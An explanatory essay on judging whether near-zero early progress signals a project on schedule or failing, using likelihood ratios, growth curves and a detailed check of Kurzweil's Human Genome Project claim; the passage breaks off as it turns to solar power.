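# When near-zero early progress means a project is on schedule, and when it means failure

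## Why can the same low number mean opposite things?

People who fund, run or criticise a long project usually want to know partway through whether it will work, and the most readily available figure is the share of the goal reached so far. When that share is close to zero, some observers conclude that the project has failed and others that it is going to plan. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil took the second view of the Human Genome Project, arguing that although it had finished only 1 per cent after seven years of a 15-year schedule, it "was right on schedule" because seven more yearly doublings would complete it. At a steady rate of 1 per cent every seven years, the project would have taken seven centuries.

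### Basic terms

The *completion fraction* is the share of a stated goal achieved so far, measured in a stated unit. The same progress can give different fractions in different units. If a couple moving house have packed 5 of their 100 boxes but emptied none of their six rooms, their completion fraction is 5 per cent in boxes and zero in rooms.

A *planned curve* is the fraction of a project that should be complete at each date, according to a plan written beforehand. Suppose a student with a 100-page thesis due in June writes a plan in January to read for two months, have 20 pages by the end of April, and write the rest in May. If she has no pages at the end of February, she is on schedule. If she had instead drawn the curve in March to account for the missing pages, nobody could use it to check her progress.

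The expected shape of a progress curve depends on the *growth process*, the rule by which progress accumulates. Someone painting a fence works at a roughly steady rate, so half the time should yield about half the fence. A cake is ready all at once, so halfway through baking there is nothing to eat. Duckweed spreads over a pond by repeated doubling. If its *doubling time*, the time the covered area takes to double, is one day, a pond with 1 per cent cover will be full within a week, since six doublings make 64 per cent and a seventh would make 128. But a pond with 1 per cent cover looks the same if the weed is about to stop growing.

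An observer needs to know more than the covered area to tell the two ponds apart. A *leading indicator* is a quantity, such as cost per unit or capacity, that changes before the completion fraction does. Suppose a couple has saved 2 per cent of a house deposit, and a pay rise has just tripled what they put aside each month. The monthly amount is a leading indicator because it has already risen, while the balance has hardly changed.

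A *reference class* is a set of comparable past cases used to judge a new one. A family about to rebuild its kitchen can ask the neighbours how long theirs took and how many of the builders never finished. The *base rate* is the share of the class that ended in a given way. Choosing the class takes judgement because the kitchen belongs to several, such as kitchens in that street, kitchens fitted by that builder and kitchens in houses with old wiring, and these may have quite different records.

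### The likelihood ratio

Interpreting a low number requires two more figures: how often projects that eventually succeed look this bad at the same point, and how often projects that eventually fail do. The first figure divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, or Bayes factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that comparing two hypotheses in light of evidence requires only this ratio, whatever the size of each figure, and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. The odds of success after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

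Suppose that 100 of 200 projects will succeed and 100 will fail, so a project picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of success. At their midpoint, 10 of the future successes and 60 of the future failures have a completion fraction of 1 per cent or less. Of these 70 projects, 10 will succeed, so a project with such a low figure has about a 14 per cent chance of success. The likelihood ratio is 10/60, or about 0.17.

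In another line of work, most progress comes late, and 80 of the future successes and 90 of the future failures have this same low figure at the midpoint. Of the 170 projects with that figure, 80 will succeed, so the chance of success falls only to 47 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.89. Doctors use the same ratio to interpret diagnostic tests. As a rough guideline, *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* describes a ratio between 0.1 and 0.2 as a moderate decrease in the likelihood of disease, and one between 0.5 and 1 as a minimal decrease.

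The starting odds also matter. The table applies both ratios to projects whose odds looked poor, even or good before anyone saw the midpoint figure.

| Chance of success beforehand | Afterwards, if 10% of successes and 60% of failures look this bad | Afterwards, if 80% of successes and 90% of failures look this bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% | 47% |
| 80% | 40% | 78% |

The "right on schedule" argument shows that a successful project would be at 1 per cent by now, but not how many failing projects would look this bad too. If nearly all of them would, the low number barely changes the chance of success, so it is no reason to give up or to be confident. It counts in a project's favour only if successes show it more often than failures do. This could happen if, for instance, careful teams spend the first half building tools while careless ones rush out early results. If 60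 per cent of successes and 40 per cent of failures looked this bad, even odds of success would rise to 60 per cent.

Conference organisers cannot tell from a low early count of abstracts whether their meeting will fail or be popular. *How to organize an online conference* (2021), which draws lessons from an astronomy meeting, advises organisers not to worry when very few abstracts come in at first, because at most half arrive more than a week before the deadline. These late submissions also mean that organisers cannot gauge interest in the meeting until a few days before the deadline, even if they have contracts with suppliers to adjust.

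Crowdfunding is close to the opposite case. On Kickstarter, a project's creator sets a funding goal and a deadline, and receives nothing if the pledges fall short. Etter, Grossglauser and Thiran (2013), in *Launch Hard or Go Home!*, followed 16,042 campaigns and tried to predict each outcome from the money pledged so far. One of their methods in effect builds a small reference class for each campaign. It finds the 25 past campaigns with the most similar pledge histories and counts how many reached their goals. After 15 per cent of a campaign's duration, the predictions were right more than 85 per cent of the time. An earlier method that used only facts known at launch, such as the category and the size of the goal, was right 68 per cent of the time. Tran, Dontham and colleagues (2016), in *How to Succeed in Crowdfunding*, got a similar result with a different method on 11,675 projects. Their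 accuracy was 75.3 per cent without pledge data and 83.6 per cent with data from the first tenth of the campaign.

Accuracy can be roughly converted into a likelihood ratio. If a forecaster were 85 per cent accurate for both successes and failures, a forecast of failure would have a likelihood ratio of 15/85, or about 0.18, almost the same as in the harsher of the two invented cases. Early pledges are probably so informative because of how campaigns grow. Tran and colleagues divided each campaign into 100 equal time slots and found that nearly 15 per cent of the money came in the first slot, with another rush towards the deadline. A campaign with almost nothing after several days has missed the early burst of money that campaigns normally get.

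Kickstarter's *Stats* page, which is updated daily, has enough data to calculate an exact likelihood ratio for a related observation, that a project raised more than 20 per cent of its goal at some point. All 257,336 funded projects did so, as did 69,213 (19 per cent) of the 364,448 that failed. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5.3, and knowing that a project passed this mark raises its estimated chance of success from 41 per cent to 79 per cent. However, the page gives only final totals, so we cannot tell from it how many funded projects were still below 20 per cent at their midpoint, which someone watching a slow campaign would need to know.

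### Why remembered cases mislead

Few people who defend a slow project have such percentages. They have examples of other projects that began badly and later succeeded. Krakovsky (2004) recounts how Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, became suspicious of this kind of evidence at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker had found these founders unusually persistent after early failures and good at winning over sceptics. Denrell thought the same traits were "also necessary in order to fail spectacularly", since a bad idea becomes very expensive only when somebody sticks with it and persuades others to pay.

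Low early numbers are hard to interpret partly because records of failure disappear. Denrell's paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* points out that the organisations we can observe today are the ones that survived when many others did not, and that books and the business press concentrate on the successful survivors. Hindsight adds to the bias. Denrell told Krakovsky that people describe the same decision as visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly.

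In the harsher case, 70 of the 200 projects looked bad at the midpoint, and 10 of those succeeded. If people retell all ten successes and none of the 60 failures, a listener hears of ten slow starters that all succeeded. Even if people also retell one failure in ten, the listener hears of ten successes and six failures, and would put a slow starter's chance of success at 63 per cent when it is really 14 per cent. The stories may all be accurate, and they show that some successful projects look this bad early on, but they give almost no information about how many failed projects do.

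The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on cases of this kind in a 1967 book on 11 development projects. He argued that planners typically underestimate the difficulties ahead, and that this is fortunate, because they would otherwise never begin and because they then solve the problems with inventiveness they had not foreseen. He called this the Hiding Hand. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the idea on a database of 2,062 large projects, 327 of which had data on both costs and benefits. They compared construction cost and first-year use with the estimates made when the sponsors decided to build. On average, the 327 projects cost 53 per cent more than estimated and delivered 11 per cent less use. The pattern Hirschman described, in which benefits exceed their estimate by more than costs do, held in 22 per cent of cases.

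Flyvbjerg and Sunstein easily found real examples of Hirschman's Hiding Hand, such as Denmark's Great Belt toll bridge, which cost 45 per cent more than planned and attracted 90 per cent more use. They object to choosing cases by their outcome and then generalising from them, an error that social scientists call sampling on the dependent variable. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) also lists a Pakistani paper mill, one of Hirschman's favourite examples, among several that failed soon after his study ended.

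Neither work measures early progress, so the 22 per cent is not the success rate of slow starters. It does show how much a collection of success stories can differ from the full record. To estimate the rate for slow starters reliably, researchers would need to list every project that looked this bad at its midpoint, before anyone knew the outcomes, and follow all of them to the end.

### Three separate questions

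People arguing about a low number often confuse three questions: whether the project will succeed at all, whether it will succeed by its deadline, and whether it is worth continuing. Kurzweil says critics of the genome project called its goal impossible, but his reply was about the schedule.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team whose forecast was far more optimistic than the record of similar teams. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled the team in Israel to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons, and felt they were doing well. Asked separately how long a finished draft would take, every member estimated between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about similar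 teams at the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He judged this team to be slightly below average.

Judged by that reference class, the team was more likely than not to finish but had almost no chance of doing so in two years. Kahneman writes, "We should have quit that day." The team carried on, though none of them wanted to spend six more years on something with a 40 per cent chance of failure. The book took another eight years, by which time the education ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it. A two-year estimate is hard to defend when no known case had taken less than seven, even though Fox was working from memory and Kahneman calls the accuracy of his forecast a fluke.

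Whether a project will ever succeed and whether it will succeed by its deadline are separate questions, and each needs its own likelihood ratio. A slow start may barely change the chance of eventual success but nearly rule out success by the deadline. On Kickstarter the two questions have the same answer, because a campaign that reaches its goal a day late has failed. This limits what we can learn about research from the pledge data, because research funders can often extend the deadline.

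Whether a project is worth continuing depends on its chance of success, the value of the result, the remaining cost and the other uses of the money, but not on money already spent. If failure would yield nothing, a project with a 14 per cent chance of success is worth continuing when success would be worth ten times the remaining cost, because the expected return is 1.4 times that cost. A project with a 47 per cent chance is not worth continuing if success would be worth only one and a half times the remaining cost, because the expected return is about 0.7 times that cost.

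Funders can also change a project instead of stopping it or continuing it as planned. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, studied ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research. Its staff can abandon a project, or shrink or expand its budget or timeline. They found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

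## What share of the work should be done by now?

Judging whether a project is late requires comparing it with what an on-time project would have completed by the same date. The expected fraction of work completed depends on how progress grows over time. In the formulas below, T is the planned length of the project and t is the time elapsed.

### Steady work and repeated doubling

A crew that completes the same amount of work every year should have finished a fraction t/T of the work after t years of a T-year project. Halfway through a 15-year project, that is 50 per cent.

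Repeated doubling is easier to work out backwards. If the completed amount doubles every d years and reaches 100 per cent at time T, it must be at 50 per cent one doubling time before the end, 25 per cent two doubling times before, and so on. At time t there are (T − t)/d doublings left, so the expected fraction is 2^(−(T − t)/d). With a doubling time of one year, a 15-year project has 7.5 doublings left at its midpoint and should be 0.55 per cent complete. A project at 1 per cent by then is about ten months ahead of this curve. However, the curve leaves half the work for the final year, so the team must be able to do as much in that year as in the previous 14.

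### The S-shaped curves of project management

Most engineering projects fit neither pattern well. A team usually starts small, grows to a peak and shrinks as the work runs out, so its cumulative spending follows an S-shaped curve. But the standard formulas for forecasting a project's end assume straight lines, as Warburton, De Marco and Sciuto (2017) point out in *Earned schedule formulation using nonlinear cost estimates at completion*.

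The best-known S-curve in the field comes from Peter Norden, who studied hardware development at IBM between 1956 and 1964. According to Shape of Code's *The Norden-Rayleigh model* (2024), Norden assumed that the rate of work equals the work remaining multiplied by a factor that grows steadily with time as the team learns. This gives the Rayleigh curve, in which the work done by time t is K(1 − e^(−at²)), where K is the total work and a sets the pace.

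The curve approaches K without reaching it, so analysts need a convention for when the project ends. Chelson, Coleman and colleagues (2004), in *Rayleigh Curves*, put the end at 97 per cent of K, so a = 3.51/T². Halfway to T, the curve has reached 58 per cent of K, which is 60 per cent of the work done by T. The rate of work peaks about 38 per cent of the way to T.

American military cost analysts use the same 60 per cent as a rule of thumb for spending. Brown (2015), in *Accuracy of Time Phasing Aircraft Development using the Continuous Distribution Function*, could trace the rule only to an unpublished study from around 1980, and checked it on 26 military aircraft programmes. On average, the programmes had spent 56.3 per cent of their money halfway through their schedules. Among those that began in 1985 or later, the share ranged from 46 to 80 per cent, and upgrades of existing aircraft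 tended to spend earlier than new designs.

These are shares of money, and a programme can spend 60 per cent of its budget and achieve little. There is some evidence that results follow a similar curve. Warburton and colleagues cite several studies in which completed work, measured by the planned cost of finished tasks, also came close to a Rayleigh curve.

For activities made up of many similar tasks, the project-management consultant Neal Whitten recommends a "50/70 rule": 70 per cent of the work should be done after 50 per cent of the time. In his example in *The s-shape curve* (1999), a writer has 20 days to produce 100 pages, so she should have 70 by day 10. If she has only 50, Whitten thinks she will almost certainly finish late, because work slows again in the difficult final phase. A Rayleigh curve that reaches 50 pages on day 10 ends on day 23.

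Whitten gives no data for the 70 per cent figure. A column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM puts the figure for software at 90 per cent. That looks too high even by the column's own account, because the Rayleigh curve it describes, which peaks a third of the way through, reaches only 68 per cent by half-time.

All these curves start slowly, but the slow part is short. A 15-year project on a Rayleigh curve passes 1 per cent after nine and a half months and should reach 3.6 per cent after 18 months. Someone who assumed steady work would then forecast a total of 42 years, even though the project is exactly on schedule. If the project is still at 1 per cent at the midpoint, a slow start no longer explains it, because a Rayleigh curve that took 7.5 years to reach 1 per cent would need about 142 years to finish.

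Shape of Code also describes a rival model, which F. N. Parr proposed in 1980. Parr argued that solving one problem reveals others, so the pace depends on how much the team has already done. This produces a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling. Both models fit the effort recorded on one large software project reasonably well. A logistic curve that runs from 1 to 99 per cent over 15 years doubles roughly every 14 months at first, but reaches 50 per cent at the midpoint. A project that is 1 per cent done at the midpoint is on schedule only if its progress keeps doubling almost to the end.

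### Preparation followed by production

Some projects produce nothing countable while people design, recruit and build equipment. If a project lasts T years, with p years of preparation followed by steady production, the fraction expected to be complete after t years is zero until p and (t − p)/(T − p) afterwards. A 15-year project should be 25 per cent complete at its midpoint if preparation takes five years, but should have nothing to count by then if preparation takes eight.

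In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Frederick Brooks allowed a third of a project's schedule for planning, a sixth for writing code, a quarter for testing components and a quarter for testing the whole system. On a 12-month project that follows his rule, the programmers have written no code after four months. After six months, they have written all of the code and tested none of it, so the share of work done at the halfway point depends on whether it is measured by code written or code tested.

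Preparation convincingly explains a low figure only if it has a planned end date and produces things an observer can check, such as a finished design or a working machine. Otherwise a stuck team can keep saying it is preparing until its funding runs out.

In an all-or-nothing project, such as baking a cake, the expected fraction is zero until T and 100 per cent at T. Ordinary work can look the same because of how managers record progress. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *EVM Process* describes several methods of crediting work, including 0/100, which gives a task no credit until it is complete. GAO advises managers to use 0/100 only for tasks that should start and finish within one reporting period. If they treated a 15-year project as a single 0/100 task, every review before the last would show zero progress.

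The table shows the fraction of work expected to be complete 7.5 years into a 15-year project, and when each process would reach 1 per cent.

| Growth process | Expected fraction at time t | At 7.5 years | Reaches 1% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | t/T | 50% | 2 months |
| Rayleigh curve, ending at 97% of K | (1 − e^(−3.51t²/T²))/0.97 | 60% | 9.5 months |
| 50/70 rule | 70% at half-time | 70% | Not specified |
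| Doubling every 12 months | 2^(−(T − t)/d), d = 1 | 0.55% | 8.4 years |
| Doubling every 18 months | 2^(−(T − t)/d), d = 1.5 | 3.1% | 5.0 years |
| Doubling every 24 months | 2^(−(T − t)/d), d = 2 | 7.4% | 1.7 years |
| Five years of preparation, then steady work | (t − p)/(T − p), p = 5 | 25% | 5.1 years |
| Eight years of preparation, then steady work | Zero until p, then (t − p)/(T − p), p = 8 | 0% | 8.1 years |
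| All-or-nothing | Zero until T | 0% | 15 years |

### How much depends on the doubling time

Even among projects that double, whether 1 per cent at the midpoint is enough depends on the doubling time. A project that has completed a fraction f needs log₂(1/f) more doublings to finish, or 6.64 if f is 1 per cent. If a 15-year project reaches 1 per cent at year 7 and the amount doubles every 12 months, it will finish at year 13.6, more than a year before its deadline. If doubling takes 18 months, it will finish at year 17 and be 40 per cent complete at the deadline. If doubling takes 24 months, it will finish at year 20.3 and be 16 per cent complete at the deadline.

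Each extra month of doubling time delays the end by 6.64 months, because the delay recurs at every doubling. The longest doubling time that still meets the deadline is 14.5 months. In one talk, Kurzweil (2007) placed the genome project's 1 per cent at seven and a half years instead of seven, which lowers the limit to 13.5 months. Anyone defending a schedule therefore has to know the doubling time to within a month or two, not just that progress is exponential.

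The doubling time cannot be calculated from the level at year 7 alone, since all three projects stand at 1 per cent, but a measurement from another date helps. At year 6, the project that doubles every 12 months stood at 0.50 per cent, the 18-month one at 0.63 and the 24-month one at 0.71. A project that had progressed steadily from the start to 1 per cent at year 7 would have stood at 0.86 per cent. Telling them apart requires measurements at both dates that are accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the whole goal.

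Two measurements give a doubling time only if the process is doubling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. The share was 1 per cent in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. An exponential curve through these two points doubles about every 32 days and reaches 100 per cent in October 2026. A logistic curve through the same points reaches 90 per cent around the new year, and a straight line reaches 100 per cent in November 2027.

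### What could make progress double

A forecast of repeated doubling is more believable if something is known to cause the doubling, such as falling unit cost. If a project has a fixed annual budget and the cost of each unit of output halves every year, the same money buys twice as much each year. Halfway through 15 years, such a project has 0.55 per cent of its final total, as the doubling formula predicts.

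Costs may also fall with experience rather than time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, from Wright's law, in which it falls as a power of cumulative production. Under Wright's law, each doubling of total production to date cuts the unit cost by the same percentage, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate.

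Wright's law does not normally produce repeated doubling on a fixed budget. Unit cost is proportional to z^(−α), where z is cumulative production and α measures how strongly experience lowers cost. A fixed budget therefore buys new output at a rate proportional to z^α. If a project starts from almost nothing and α is below 1, z grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−α)). A learning rate of 20 per cent means an α of 0.32, so z grows as t^1.47 and the project should be 36 per cent complete at half-time. Repeated doubling on a fixed budget would require an α of 1, which is a learning rate of 50 per cent.

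The two laws can both hold when cumulative production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that cumulative production tends to follow a fairly smooth exponential trend, which is why the two laws give similar forecasts. A project with a fixed grant and a modest learning rate cannot rely on that trend, because it requires growing production. The project's defenders would have to show that its unit cost is falling quickly with time, for instance because suppliers are improving equipment for a much larger market.

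A project's output can also double repeatedly if the project uses that output to produce more. In a literacy campaign where everyone who can read teaches one new person every year, the number of readers doubles yearly. If each reader teaches only one person and then stops, the campaign adds the same number of readers every year. The two campaigns may have equally few readers at the end of the first year, but counting how many people are still teaching distinguishes them. Growth in the first campaign slows once most people can read, because teachers struggle to find pupils.

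A third cause is tools that help build better tools. Chan and colleagues describe how AI systems could do a growing share of the work of developing their successors, which would then do still more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that some version of this loop already operates, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their research. It distinguishes this from a loop strong enough to accelerate progress without more computing power or human researchers.

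The strength of the loop depends on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, r. This number compares the growth in research labour from better AI with the extra labour each further advance requires as easy ideas run out. Once AI does all the research, progress continues at a constant pace if r is exactly 1, slows if r is lower, and accelerates if r is higher. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They warn that the data are limited, and the estimates apply to full automation, which AI companies have not yet reached.

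Self-improving tools may also leave parts of the work untouched. If a tool makes two-thirds of a job instantaneous but cannot help with the remaining third, the whole job goes only three times as fast, however good the tool becomes. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the possible obstacles, along with the computing power for experiments and training runs that can take three months or more. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the importance of computing power depends on whether researchers' thinking can replace experiments. If it can, more AI labour speeds up progress, but if each idea needs its own large experiment, the supply of computers sets the pace.

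### What rules doubling out

A crew of fixed size with unchanging tools cannot keep doubling its output. Brooks gives the example of three people with a four-month task, who should pass one of four milestones each month but take two months to reach the first. If they misjudged only the first part, nine person-months of work remain and they will finish at month five. If they underestimated every part equally, 18 person-months remain and they will finish at month eight. Either way they will miss the deadline, because nothing suggests they will work faster than planned.

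Adding people helps only when they can divide the work. Brooks points out that a pregnancy takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it, and that debugging software is often similar, because programmers have to find one fault before they can look for the next. If a project has ten steps that must be done in order and each takes a year, extra money will not finish it in three years.

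Even divisible work becomes harder to coordinate as a team grows. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must coordinate. Ten people make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so doubling the team more than quadruples the number of pairs. Experienced staff must also stop their own work to train newcomers. Brooks concluded, while admitting he was oversimplifying, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. His argument applies less to work such as picking cotton, where people hardly need to talk to one another. A project of that kind could double its output by doubling its workforce.

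### Choosing the curve after the result

Someone who sees a poor result can nearly always find a growth process that makes it look acceptable. At the midpoint of a 15-year project, 10 per cent is on schedule if the doubling time is 27 months, 1 per cent if it is 13.5 months, 0.1 per cent if it is 9 months and 0.01 per cent if it is just under 7. No doubling time can explain a figure of exactly zero, but a long preparation or an all-or-nothing goal can. People can offer these explanations for failing projects as easily as for successful ones, so an explanation chosen to fit the result leaves the likelihood ratio near 1.

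Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in theories built to fit known facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes John Worrall's view that data used to set a theory's free parameter, or adjustable quantity, support the finished theory only if there is independent evidence for its core claim. Here the core claim is that progress doubles, and the free parameter is the doubling time. If the defender calculated the 13.5-month doubling time from the 1 per cent and the deadline, the 1 per cent cannot also be evidence that progress is doubling.

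Some philosophers don't think the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued that predictions seem more impressive only because the people who make them usually have other grounds for their theory. Colin Howson gave the example of estimating the mix of black and white tickets in an urn. After many draws, the estimate is well supported even though it was built from those same draws, because there are good reasons to trust the model of random drawing. Likewise, it is legitimate to estimate a doubling time from progress data when there is separate evidence of doubling, such as records showing that capacity has doubled every year. A defender who has only the low figure and the deadline has no such evidence.

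Project auditors insist on a planned progress curve from the start to guard against after-the-fact explanations. GAO warns of the "rubber baseline", a planned budget that managers keep shifting to match what they have spent, which hides overruns until they are difficult or impossible to correct. The plan also has to use the right deadline. GAO found that contractors on NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, were reporting progress against an internal launch date of December 2017, although NASA had committed to November 2018. Congress and other outsiders could not readily see from those reports whether NASA would keep its commitment.

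If nobody wrote a planned curve at the start, someone defending the project can still predict next year's figure. Suppose a 15-year project has reached 1 per cent at 7.5 years. If it is doubling just fast enough to finish on time, it should reach 1.8 per cent a year later. If it has just finished a long preparation and will produce steadily from now on, it should reach 14 per cent. If it has been working steadily all along, it will reach only 1.1 per cent, and a result that low would count against both optimistic explanations.

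## Did "one per cent is on schedule" hold for the genome and for solar power?

Ray Kurzweil has long cited the Human Genome Project as a case where very little early progress was no cause for alarm, and he later applied the same reasoning to solar power. The genome project finished on time, but it was well past 1 per cent at its midpoint, and repeated doubling explains only part of its progress. Solar power has grown enormously, but far more slowly than Kurzweil forecast.

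### Kurzweil's versions of the genome story

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year international effort to read the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, as quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, describes early doubts about the schedule among biochemists who had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century or longer.

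The retellings differ on how far the project had got by the middle. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that it was at 1 per cent after seven years, but a year earlier Kurzweil (2006) gave 2 per cent after ten. The two figures cannot both be right if progress doubled every year, because a project at 1 per cent in year seven would have reached 8 per cent by year ten. With the same yearly doubling, a project at 2 per cent in year ten would have missed its deadline by nearly eight months.

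The story's starting point fits the actual finish date better. If laboratories had read one ten-thousandth of the genome by 1990 and doubled the total every year, they would have finished in 2003, the year they actually did. They would have read 1.3 per cent after seven years and 2.6 per cent after eight.

### What the project had finished by 1998

In October 1998, eight years into the genome project, its American leaders published a plan for the next five years. By then, laboratories around the world had finished about 180 million bases of human sequence, or 6 per cent. A project that doubles every year and finishes in year 15 would have only 0.8 per cent by year 8, so the genome project was almost three years ahead of the curve Kurzweil was defending.

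Kurzweil's 1 per cent was probably too low. In late 1998, the laboratories could sequence about 90 million bases a year. If they had never worked faster, they must have finished at least 90 million bases (3 per cent) by the project's seventh anniversary and 4.5 per cent six months later. They would have passed 1 per cent by early 1997. The claim of 2 per cent after ten years is much less accurate, since a rough draft covered most of the genome by then.

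The plan that the project's leaders wrote in 1993 is a better test than any doubling curve. Their goal for 1998 was 80 million bases across all the organisms being sequenced, which included bacteria, yeast, worms and flies as well as humans. Even if all 80 million had been human, they would have made up only 2.7 per cent of the human genome. The laboratories finished 291 million bases, of which 180 million were human, or 6 per cent of the human genome, so the project was well ahead of its plan.

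The planners expected so little sequence because they had put mapping first. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024) compares assembling them to solving a jigsaw puzzle in which many pieces look alike. A map of landmarks along each chromosome helps researchers see where a fragment belongs. The project's scientists did not turn from mapping to sequencing the human genome until 1996, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

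The maps let outsiders check the project's progress while almost none of the human genome had been sequenced. Researchers published a genetic map in September 1994 that was at least twice as detailed as the 1993 goal. By 1998 they had placed 52,000 physical landmarks, against a goal of 30,000. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) notes that the project had already described itself as two years ahead of schedule in 1995, when it had hardly begun sequencing the human genome.

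The genome project's progress looks more like preparation followed by production than like 15 years of doubling. But production was not steady. If six years of preparation had been followed by nine years of steady sequencing, the project would have been 22 per cent complete in year eight, far above the real figure. The laboratories had to become much faster to finish on time.

### Why the linear forecast failed

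In October 1998 about 2,820 million bases remained to be sequenced. At 90 million a year, that would have taken 31 years, until around 2030. At the average rate since 1990, it would have taken another 125 years, close to the century that Kurzweil's sceptics expected. Both forecasts assume that capacity would stop growing, but in 1998 there were good reasons to expect it to keep growing.

One reason was that sequencing was getting cheaper. Kurzweil (2006) puts the cost of sequencing a base at $10 in 1990, and by 1998 it was about 50 cents, so it had halved roughly every 22 months. Another reason was that the methods had worked on whole genomes. The yeast sequence came out in 1996 and the sequence of the bacterium *E. coli* in 1997, while the sequence of the worm *C. elegans* was 80 per cent complete and due within two months. The planners set a target of sequencing 500 million bases a year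 by 2003, at no more than 25 cents each. At that rate, the remaining human sequence would take less than six years.

Besides cheaper sequencing, the project needed a larger sequencing budget and partners to share the work. At 50 cents a base, the rest of the genome would have cost $1.4 billion, about eight times what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on the whole project in 1998. Even at half that price, it would have cost about four years' spending at that level. The project's American leaders expected to produce 60 to 70 per cent of the sequence and counted on foreign laboratories for the rest, including the Sanger Centre in Britain, which the Wellcome Trust funded.

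The new plan called for a third of the human sequence to be finished by the end of 2001 and all of it by the end of 2003. Going from 6 per cent to a third in that time meant doubling about every 15 months, as did going from a third to the whole. So for the last five years, the people running the project expected almost exactly the kind of growth that Kurzweil described. Besides the low figure and the deadline, they could base this expectation on their costs, their capacity and the machines they knew were coming.

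Kurzweil's argument also leaves out competition. In May 1998, the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later called Celera Genomics, that would do its own sequencing of the human genome. Francis Collins, who directed the NIH's genome institute, admitted that this had a "crystallizing effect" on the decision to aim for 2003 instead of 2005, according to *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*. Collins insisted that the public laboratories could meet the new date anyway and would have kept it even if Celera had pulled out. Many people in the private sector did not believe him.

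Robert Waterston, who ran one of the largest sequencing centres, gave Celera more credit. Russo reports in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* that Waterston, in a talk, attributed the 1998 acceleration to new and better sequencing machines and to Celera's announcement. Nobody can say how fast the public project would have gone without a rival. It was ahead of schedule before Celera existed, so it might well have met the original 2005 deadline. But a smooth curve drawn in 1997 could not have included the effect of a future competitor.

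### What counted as finished

Waterston also told the audience that the centres had produced "a disappointing 10 percent" of the human sequence by 1998, not 6 percent. He was probably including unfinished sequence, which was accumulating in public databases about twice as fast as finished sequence.

The planners required finished sequence to have no more than one error in 10,000 bases and to run in long unbroken stretches. A "working draft" had to cover at least 90 per cent of the genome with 99 per cent accuracy, but could have many gaps. Laboratories produced the draft by sequencing random pieces of DNA, a process they had largely automated. Closing the gaps took much more labour.

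President Clinton announced the first draft in the summer of 2000, according to WNYC's *The Human Genome Project* (2010). Taylor and colleagues say the draft sequences published in 2001 covered about 90 per cent of the genome. If Waterston's 10 per cent is the right starting point, coverage had doubled about every seven months since 1998. Someone counting only finished sequence would have seen much less progress.

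The laboratories completed the project in April 2003, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Human Genome Project (HGP)*, but they did not have every base. Taylor and colleagues report that the final version covered 99 per cent of the euchromatin, the loosely packed DNA that contains most genes, and still had 341 gaps. It also lacked long repetitive regions elsewhere. Another group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, filled in the nearly 200 million unresolved bases and published the result in 2022. With those bases included in the total, the 2003 version covered about 93 per cent of the genome.

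| Date | What is counted | Share complete |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | Finished human sequence | 6% |
| 1998 | Human sequence produced, according to Waterston | 10% |
| 2000–2001 | Working draft | About 90% |
| 2003 | Finished sequence, as a share of euchromatin | 99% |
| 2003 | Finished sequence, as a share of the whole genome | About 93% |

The project's leaders set the standard for completion in advance, rather than lowering it at the last minute to meet the deadline. In 1998, several members of the committee reviewing the plan worried that someone could declare the genome complete when 2003 arrived. The planners therefore stated that "complete" meant the DNA that laboratories could copy and sequence with existing technology, and that some gaps would remain. They finished two years early by that definition, but would have been 17 years late if the goal had been to sequence every base.

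Medical benefit would have been yet another goal. When Clinton announced the draft genome, Collins said it would reveal the keys to treating common diseases within 10 to 15 years. Ten years later, WNYC called that hope wildly optimistic.

### The same argument applied to solar power

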